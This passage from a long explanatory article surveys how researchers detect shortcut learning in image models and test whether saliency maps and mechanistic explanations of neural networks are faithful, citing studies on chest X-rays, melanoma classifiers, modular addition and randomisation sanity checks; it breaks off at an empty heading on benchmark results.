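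The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%. But this figure included the older collection, where every scan was negative and the classifier made no mistakes. On the GitHub scans alone, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly labelled 40% of the negative scans as COVID-19. The test set had only 25 negative GitHub scans, so this was about ten errors and the exact rate is uncertain. Even so, the classifier was clearly much less reliable on the GitHub scans than its overall score suggested.

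The researchers wanted to know why PubMedCLIP gave two scans similar representations, so there was no single class score for LRP to divide. They used an extension called BiLRP, which starts from a similarity score computed by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products. BiLRP then uses LRP to divide each number in a representation among the regions of the corresponding scan, and multiplies the shares from the two scans to get a relevance for every pair of regions.

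For example, suppose only one number matters, and it is 3 for the first scan and 2 for the second. The similarity is 3 × 2 = 6. If LRP traces 2 of the 3 to printed text in the first scan and 1.5 of the 2 to printed text in the second, the pair of text regions accounts for 2 × 1.5 = 3, or half the similarity. The other half comes from pairs with at least one region without printed text.

In Kauffmann and colleagues' examples, pairs of COVID-19 scans had similar representations largely because both scans had text printed on them. This could explain the false alarms if negative GitHub scans carried similar text. The researchers could have found the false alarms without BiLRP by calculating accuracy for each source, but only if they had known where each scan came from. BiLRP needs neither that information nor a finished classifier, so developers can use it before they choose a model to build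 on.

The researchers found similar problems in general-purpose models. CLIP, the model on which PubMedCLIP is based, relied partly on a printed logo when comparing pictures of garbage trucks, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures rather than the fish. The accuracy of a classifier built on Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a set of pictures that all contained people and were balanced across types of fish. For a network trained with labels, it fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%.

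### A shortcut in the fine detail

In another experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues studied factory inspection. Defects are rare and varied, so developers often train a model only on pictures of good products and have it flag anything unusual. The researchers built a simple model of this kind, D2Neighbors, which measures how much a new picture differs, pixel by pixel, from the most similar training pictures. It did well on five types of product, including bottles and pills.

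Its relevance maps looked mostly reassuring because much of the relevance fell on the actual defects, but some was spread across the background, and the maps did not show why. The researchers therefore divided the relevance by frequency as well as by pixel. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). They added a step that converts the picture into these waves and back again, which leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP score each frequency. Most of the background relevance came from high frequencies, so the model was partly responding to fine grain that had nothing to do with defects.

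To test this, the researchers replaced the original procedure for shrinking the photographs, which kept a lot of fine grain, with one that smooths the picture. The share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. The new pictures were of better quality, but with less grain, the model scored every picture as more normal, and many defects no longer reached the alarm threshold. A routine software update at a factory could cause the same failure.

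The researchers then repaired the models. For CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. For the inspection models, they blurred the input slightly.

| Model and measure | Original data | Changed data | Changed data, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

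PatchCore is a more sophisticated inspection model that compares a neural network's activations instead of pixels. The changed data for CLIP had a logo on every picture, and the data for the other two used the smoother resizing. The repairs worked well, but each targeted a weakness the researchers already knew about, and the test measured that same weakness.

### Correcting models with little data

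Most correction methods need labels showing which training pictures contain the shortcut. SpRAy can supply these labels, since each group of maps corresponds to a strategy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested how well this works when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always agrees with the right answer, as may happen in medicine. It ran each method that needs labels twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's.

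SpRAy had trouble when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the usual pattern. Developers also need these pictures to choose between corrected models. If 1% of 200 validation pictures break the pattern, that is two pictures, so a model's accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the study, this shortage made choosing a model or adjusting its settings unreliable.

Correction methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. The most consistent was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which does not need labels for the shortcut. It makes small, realistic changes to a picture until the model changes its answer. Suppose a model is meant to detect smiles but has learned to use a watermark. The method might make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth alone, and the model would switch its answer to "smiling". A teacher then labels the altered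 picture "not smiling", and the method adds it to the training data, which lacked such examples.

The teacher can be a human expert or another model that does not use the shortcut. Developers rarely have such a model, and an expert would have to judge many altered pictures. One of the study's two authors, Sidney Bender, also helped develop the method, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

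### What people have to supply, and what the maps miss

SpRAy's main advantage over testing cues one at a time is that it doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts. But someone still has to choose the propagation rule, the layer and the number of groups, and then recognise what the pictures in a group have in common. They also have to know the subject well enough to judge whether the cue is legitimate. A radiologist might recognise a highlighted patch as a real sign of disease that a programmer would mistake for an artefact. Someone should then remove or add the cue and check whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

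Grouping works best when a model uses different cues for different pictures. If it uses the same shortcut for the whole class, all the maps may fall into one group and there may be no eigengap. The Fisher vector classifier nearly did this with boats, relying on the water in almost every picture. The average map for the class revealed the problem, with most of the relevance along the bottom. The model also labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

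*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam et al., 2026) presents a way to find shortcuts linked to a known attribute, such as a patient's sex. It compares the relevance maps of three models: the audited model, one trained to predict the attribute, and a reference model trained on data balanced for the attribute. If the audited model's maps resemble the attribute model's in ways that the reference model's maps don't explain, the audited model may be using the attribute as a shortcut. Comparing the maps for each picture and then grouping the results revealed several patterns within a single dataset, which an average map would have blurred together.

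The groups also had different error rates, so an auditor could use them to decide which outputs to check first. Unlike SpRAy, this method links each group to a particular attribute, but the auditor has to suspect that attribute in advance and have data labelled with it. Achara and colleagues note that shortcuts linked to demographic attributes can be spread out and hard to tie to any one region.

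Cues that cover the whole picture are hard to identify from any map of pixels. A colour tint and the shape of a digit occupy the same pixels, so high relevance there doesn't show which one the model used. Anders and colleagues could detect some of their coloured digits only because they kept separate relevance scores for red, green and blue, which researchers often add together for display. The frequency analysis of the inspection model solved a similar problem, but it works only for cues that differ in frequency. If a model relied on a slight difference in the texture a scanner gives lung tissue, its map could still show all the relevance on the lungs, where a doctor would want it. Maps of a deeper layer can sometimes separate cues that overlap in the picture, but a person then has to find out what the units in that layer respond to.

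## Examining the mechanism of the whole model

A relevance map can give a doctor a reason to trust or question a model's diagnosis of one scan. That reason doesn't directly apply to the next scan, where the model may use a different cue. Sorting thousands of maps shows which cues the model uses across a dataset, but a hospital also needs to know what the model will do with images unlike those in the dataset.

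Knowing a model's mechanism can help researchers predict how it will behave on inputs they haven't tested. Suppose they work out that a model measures three things in the lung tissue shown in a scan, adds them up and outputs "disease" when the total is high enough. They can then predict that a hospital marker in the corner of the scan won't change the diagnosis, without testing any scans that have one. The prediction depends on the explanation being complete. If the marker also affects the output by a path the researchers missed, the prediction can be wrong even if everything they found is true.

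An incomplete explanation of a model is more useful as a reason to check some outputs than as a reason to trust the others. If researchers find a path in the model from a marker on a scan to the diagnosis, they have enough reason to double-check scans with markers, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. To trust the diagnoses for all the other scans based on how the model works, they would have to rule out every other shortcut.

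### Labelling every neuron

An image network has too many units, or *neurons*, for a person to study one at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents SemanticLens, a method that uses a second network to describe them. For each neuron, the method collects the pictures that activate it most, usually 30. It then crops each picture to the part that contributed to the activation, using a form of relevance propagation that works for single neurons. For example, one neuron's patches might all show rulers.

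The second network is a model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. A picture of a ruler and the word "ruler" get similar lists. SemanticLens averages the lists for a neuron's patches, so that an auditor can compare the neuron with any phrase. The score of neuron k for a set of phrases V is

aₖ = max over v in V of [s(v, k) − s(∅, k)]

where s is the cosine similarity of two lists (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated) and ∅ is an empty phrase. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that a neuron has to text in general. For example, if a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "ruler", 0.24 to "irregular border" and 0.22 to the empty phrase, it scores 0.08 for "ruler" and 0.02 for "irregular border".

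The auditor lists the cues the model should use and, separately, the known shortcuts, and each neuron gets a score for both lists. Ideally, every neuron that matters scores above zero on the first list and below zero on the second. A positive score on the second list is a warning. Neurons that match neither list are "unexpected", and a person has to look at their patches. Relevance scores show how much each neuron contributes to a class, so the auditor can start with the most important ones.

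The unexpected neurons can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to list. For the class "ox" in a standard network, these included neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures without an ox. The "ox" scores of pictures showing only a palm tree, only a cart or only an Indian person were easy to distinguish from those of real ox pictures (AUROC above 0.98). When all three appeared together, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half the pictures. Labelling the neurons had suggested the cues, but only this test showed how strongly they affected the output in combination.

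### Auditing a melanoma classifier

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues used it to audit a network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They listed valid cues, which included "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "large lesion". Since a single photograph cannot show a lesion changing, they represented "evolving" with signs such as a crusty surface. They also listed shortcuts, including rulers, plasters, hairs, ink marks and red skin.

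Some neurons matched the rule, including ones for blue-white veils and irregular streaks. Others corresponded to red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", while scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma". This is a good reason to double-check an "other" result when the picture contains a plaster.

The researchers tried two corrections. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, and separately they retrained the network on pictures with artificial rulers, plasters and redness added at random. Both corrections slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But with the neurons removed, a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the added cues.

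The tint must have affected the output through some of the 472 remaining neurons, so the audit had not found everything that responds to redness. Oddly, the tint led the network to label more of the non-melanoma pictures as melanoma, although redness was supposed to count towards "other". This may be because the tint covered the lesion as well as the skin around it, and so changed colours that the network is supposed to use.

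The labels can also be wrong. Dreyer and colleagues tested them by generating pictures of what each label described and measuring how strongly the neuron responded. On VGG-16, the type of network in the melanoma audit, SemanticLens scored 0.39 with a large set of labels for parts, colours and textures, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two rival methods and 0.20 for random labels. With another set of labels, SemanticLens did better than both rivals. These tests used networks that classify everyday objects, and the melanoma network may be easier to label because its training included a penalty that tends to make neurons more specific.

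Another limit is that the relevance scores come from test pictures. If no test picture contains a particular cue, the neuron for that cue will look unimportant.

### Ablation and activation patching

A label such as "ruler" is a hypothesis about a neuron. To test what a component does, researchers change its activation and see what happens to the output. In *ablation*, they set the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs and copy the activation from one run into the other.

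Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used patching to find the parts of language models that do arithmetic. They might give a model "226 − 68 =" and replace one component's activation with its value for "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the model should become less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They measured the effect as

E = ½ [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

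where P is a probability before patching and P* is the same probability afterwards. If the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the first term is 2. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the second is 1, so E is 1.5.

These methods can miss components that do the same job. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. So when an ablation has no effect, the component may be irrelevant or may have a backup.

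### Printed text on chest X-rays

This ambiguity affects *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), a study of all 144 *attention heads* in one vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, and its attention heads control how much information each patch passes on. For an X-ray with text in the corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of that text. An equal split among the 196 patches would have given each one 0.5%.

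On 123 of 200 X-rays, this head's attention to the top left corner was more than twice its attention to the centre. When the researchers painted over the corner with imitation tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on those 123 X-rays and hardly changed on the others. The researchers found similar heads in two other vision transformers. Training the whole network further on 200 X-rays barely changed the head's behaviour.

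These experiments show that printed text attracts the head's attention. To see whether this attention affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed the head from an existing classifier built on the same type of network. The prediction changed for 4.9% of the pictures where the head favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. When they also removed two more heads with narrowly focused attention, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%.

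They conclude that other components carry the same information, and that tests of a model's outputs cannot detect this kind of shortcut. But the results would look the same if the classifier hardly used the text. The head came from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so it may respond to high-contrast text for reasons unrelated to disease.

The researchers measured only how erasing the text changed the head's attention. A more direct test would compare the diagnoses before and after erasing the text or swapping it for another hospital's. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the head's attention to the text would be a poor reason to distrust them.

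### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have come much closer to a complete explanation in very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17.

The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b with the identity

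cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for sines, which gives the position of the sum. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over all its frequencies. The network that the researchers studied most closely used five frequencies. Here are the scores for three possible answers to 100 + 30, if every frequency has the same weight:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
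|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With the first frequency alone, 25 would score almost as well as 17. The other frequencies rule it out.

Ablation supported this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the network's error. Removing everything else reduced the already tiny error by 70%, so the network's accuracy didn't depend on the part of the output that the explanation leaves out.

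A user could rely on the explanation to trust this network on every sum, but testing all 12,769 pairs of numbers would be easier. The explanation was more informative about training. The network learned from 30% of the pairs and at first only memorised them. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, but by tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see the general method forming from about pass 1,400. They knew which frequencies to track only because they had already studied the finished network.

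An explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for modular addition. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to check the explanation again.

Whether a mechanism looks understandable can also depend on the mathematics used to study it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If researchers describe each number by its size, the networks seem to use every frequency at once, with no simple pattern. Describing each number by its exponent instead leaves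 only a few frequencies.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so testing them all gives the true accuracy to compare with each proven minimum.

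The networks had all learned much the same mechanism. Each attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. With 50, 20, 10 and 5, nearly all the attention goes to 50. With 50, 49, 49 and 49, only about 53% does (3.4 out of 6.4). This suggests that inputs with several numbers close to the largest are the riskiest.

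One proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, it must also be right on their mixture, 12, 50, 7, 30. The researchers therefore had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations.

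| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Checking only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Using the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than testing every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also identifies individual inputs on which the network must be right, so a user could accept those answers and check the rest. The guarantee covers only lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

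The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume that anything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. In the part of the network that directs attention, the main pattern was about 600 times as strong as the next one. But small errors remained in several parts of the calculation, and in the worst case they all add up. Simplifying each part separately made the guarantee useless, even though the actual errors stayed small.

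*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations of a mechanism. A more accurate explanation should give a higher guarantee, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and their mechanisms are messier. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the later layers then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance on their measure.

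Most of the important neurons follow simple rules of thumb. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results from 140 to 160, and a third for results ending in 8. For 226 − 68, 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind.

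Anthropic described a related mechanism in a 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total at around 92, while another determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, the two paths gave 95.

The circle mechanism gives a reason to trust every sum in its range, but the rules of thumb don't. A correct answer to 226 − 68 shows only that enough rules work for that subtraction, and another subtraction may depend on different neurons. To predict where the model fails, researchers would have to find combinations of numbers for which there are too few rules or the rules conflict. Nikankin and colleagues located the circuit using prompts the model had answered correctly, so their 96% figure describes cases where the model succeeds.

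If Claude adds using these two paths, its mistakes should often be off by exactly ten, and they should become common wherever its estimates are poor. Totals ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by four still leads to 95, while one off by six would lead to 85 or 105. Researchers could test this prediction on thousands of sums.

Anthropic's method explains one prompt at a time. It produces an *attribution graph*, which traces how internal features led to a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed these graphs on a smaller model before applying them to Claude. A graph for 36 + 59 explains in detail how the model computed that sum, but a further test would be necessary to find out whether it adds other numbers in the same way.

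### Coverage and cost

Anthropic argues that seeing a model's mechanisms allows people to check whether it is "worthy of our trust". The main advantage over per-input explanations is that examining the whole model can cover inputs it has not yet received. A per-input explanation is available only after the input arrives, and it helps only if someone reads it. Many systems make decisions faster than people can review them. For these systems, it is much better to find a dangerous rule in advance, as the pneumonia researchers did when they read that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

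The main disadvantage is the effort required. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a network with a single layer, whereas a relevance map takes one backward pass through the network. They say that larger models would require automated methods. Some laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain whole models.

An explanation of the whole model may also fail to explain a particular prediction. A dermatologist with one photograph wants to know whether the plaster affected this result. A catalogue of 512 neurons doesn't answer that until someone works out which neurons mattered for this photograph. Readable models avoid this problem because the same curves explain both the whole model and each prediction.

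For other models, a partial audit can at least show which cases need closer review. After the melanoma audit, for example, a clinic could send every photograph with a plaster or very red skin to a specialist. The clinic would need much better evidence to accept the model's outputs for all the other photographs without review.

### Auditing explanations and the unexplained remainder

Before relying on an explanation, people also need to know whether it is correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks perform the same mathematical task. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly.

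In an invented example of the danger, a model reads patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use patching to find the components responsible, counting a component as important if it raises the probability of the answer "urgent". When auditors instead compare "urgent" directly with "non-urgent", several of these components turn out to have no effect or the opposite effect.

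When a model has more than two possible answers, patching a component can raise the probability of one answer without making it more likely relative to another. Suppose a model gives "urgent" 25%, "non-urgent" 25% and "unclear" 50%. If the patch eliminates "unclear" and keeps the other two equally likely, the probability of "urgent" doubles to 50%, but so does the probability of "non-urgent".

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and objections to published work. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as trying several kinds of altered prompt, and software would trace each claim back to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The platform has no community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing an audit would not prove a study correct.

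Even a correct explanation usually leaves something out, and its average accuracy doesn't show how much the missing part matters. Suppose a model normally bases its output on the lungs, but uses a hospital marker instead on the 1% of scans that have one. An explanation based only on the lungs could predict at least 99% of the model's outputs correctly and still be wrong about every scan with a marker, which is where a doctor most needs a warning.

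In their proofs, Gross and colleagues assume the worst about everything unexplained, which is why their guarantees weaken so quickly. They doubt that a short explanation always exists for why small errors inside a network don't add up. They suggest instead estimating how the errors typically combine. This could give more useful figures for larger models, but it would not rule out an unusual input on which the errors do add up.

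## Checking whether an explanation can be believed

An explanation can be wrong because the method behind it is poor, or because the person supplying it wants to mislead. Honest mistakes are easier to catch, because an honest developer will let an auditor try any test that might expose them, whereas a dishonest one controls what the auditor sees.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful* explanation describes what the model actually computes, while a *plausible* one convinces people. Suppose a model diagnoses lung disease from a hospital marker. A relevance map that highlights the marker is faithful, even though it may look wrong to a doctor. A map that highlights a shadow on the lung is plausible but unfaithful, and the doctor would have no reason to question the diagnosis. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation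 may be the worst case. Its example is a system with a separate component that learns to write reasons by imitating human-written ones. These reasons can read well but have nothing to do with the model's decision.

Researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare with, so they usually test faithfulness by changing the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests. *Sufficiency* measures how much the output drops when researchers keep only the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, and a small drop is better. *Comprehensiveness* measures the drop when they remove those parts, and a large drop is better.

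The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its disease score if a scan has a marker in either top corner, and 0.4 if there is a shadow on the lung. A scan with two markers and a shadow scores 1. Here is how two explanations of that score would do:

| Explanation | Score with only this part kept | Score with this part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Left marker | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Lung shadow | 0.4 | 0.6 |

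The left marker ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score. The shadow ranks higher on comprehensiveness because the right marker makes up for the left one when the left one is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses this problem of accepted measures ranking the same two explanations differently. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little without the name of the test.

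Removing parts of a picture also creates an input unlike anything in the training data. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a model can give the same output for the altered picture but compute it differently. The explanation would then pass the test without describing how the model handled the original.

### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether relevance maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either progressively from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change.

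They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only memorise the labels, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Again, its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Two methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a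 trained model, and an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation even if the network cannot recognise birds.

Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted towards the answer now often counted against it. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. This also matters for layer-wise relevance propagation, because Adebayo and colleagues cite a finding that one of its variants gives the same maps as multiplying pixels by gradients in a common type of network, under certain conditions.

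### Replies from defenders

In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to develop, against an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). The workshop paper had measured the correlation between maps from a trained network and maps from the same network with randomized weights. It ignored the signs of the scores and included the black background of handwritten digits, about 80% of each picture. When the blank picture used for comparison is black, integrated gradients always gives these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network has learned, and so many shared zeros push the correlation close to 1. On the remaining pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and Sundararajan and Taly got almost the same figure by multiplying pictures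 by random numbers. With signs included, the correlation between the maps fell to zero. They added that this doesn't show that the maps are trustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed earlier failures of this check to the choice of task. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a random network's map may highlight it, just as a correct map would. They placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check.

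In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made two further objections. First, a method that produced random noise would pass with an excellent score, because its maps would always differ. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. When the researchers covered parts of pictures and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods. Several of the researchers helped develop relevance propagation, but readers can check the objection about noise for themselves.

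Randomisation tests are still useful for ruling a method out, provided the auditor runs them on the task in question and keeps the signs of the map's values. If a method's map looks the same for a fully random network as for the real one, the map cannot explain what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because maps of pure noise would also change after randomisation. The change that *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports in its maps is therefore weak support for its suggestion that they show "indeed what the model sees".

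### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

A faithful explanation may still fail to alert anyone to a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

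To confirm that a model used the cue, they added it to pictures the model had not assigned to that class and measured the share it then assigned to the class. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue and class.

They then compared relevance maps from the two kinds of model using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, four mapping methods applied to the model that used the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so someone looking for the tag could find it. However, maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an inspector could easily and wrongly conclude that a sound model was using the tag. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers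 knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested pictures without the tag, as an inspector who didn't suspect the tag might. The similarity between the two models' maps was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert an inspector. By their own scale, though, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps from most methods did differ. In practice, an inspector usually has one model and nothing to compare it with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

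The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance maps | 3 | 3 |
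| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how much a model's output depends on something the user defines with example pictures, such as stripes. All three kinds of explanation made people who had not been warned more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject it. But the warning also lowered the median rating for normal models from 4 to 3 among people who saw concept scores or no explanation. People who saw the most influential training pictures gave normal and bad models the same median rating of 3, with or without the warning.

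*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It also compares models with and without a shortcut, so it measures whether the explanations contain information about the shortcut. A person with only one model might still miss that information. The discovery that the aeroplane classifier used border strips is better evidence that inspection can find an unexpected shortcut. Researchers found this by sorting maps of many real pictures that contained the cue, an approach that Adebayo and colleagues did not test.

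### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor who can train models can also plant a shortcut. The auditor adds a cue to one class of training images, confirms that the new model uses it, and gives the explanations to a colleague who doesn't know what the cue is. If the colleague can't find it, there is little reason to expect the same method to find a similar cue in the real model. Finding a small tag is weak evidence that the method would find a cue that covers the whole picture.

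*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block as the cue in between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, in steps of ten, and trains a separate classifier each time. As the classifiers depend more on the block, they get worse at clean pictures, and a good explanation method should give less weight to the real content. This test is harder than checking whether a map ever highlights the block, because a method that always highlights bright colours would fail.

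An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a cue can test this more directly by changing the cue in the input than by studying a map. Suppose a model calls 400 scans healthy, and the auditor adds a hospital marker to the corner of each. If 360 of the diagnoses change to "disease", the marker strongly affects the output, even if the maps don't highlight it. The auditor should also add a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place. If this changes just as many diagnoses, the model may be reacting to any change in that corner rather than to the marker.

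Comparing methods can show how much an explanation depends on the choice of method. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four methods to one prediction about one person's income and got clearly different explanations. They argue that there is no uniquely correct way to divide a complicated model's output among its inputs. One method may measure the effect of a small change, while another compares the person with a reference group. So when two methods disagree, both may be accurate measures of different things. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right, since methods can share a weakness, as all four of Adebayo and colleagues' mapping methods did with blur.

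An auditor should also repeat the explanation. Some methods use random samples, so running one twice on the same model shows how much of the result is noise. Repeating the analysis on retrained models shows whether the finding comes from the data and training procedure or only from one model. Bordt and colleagues compared a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of their predictions. The explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed, perhaps because the two models had learned different rules.

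SHAP's failure in another of their comparisons is harder to excuse. SHAP is a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. On a breast-cancer dataset, they could hardly distinguish its explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy from its explanations of one trained on random labels. A doctor could not have told from the explanation whether the classifier had learned anything about cancer.

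### Recent benchmark results

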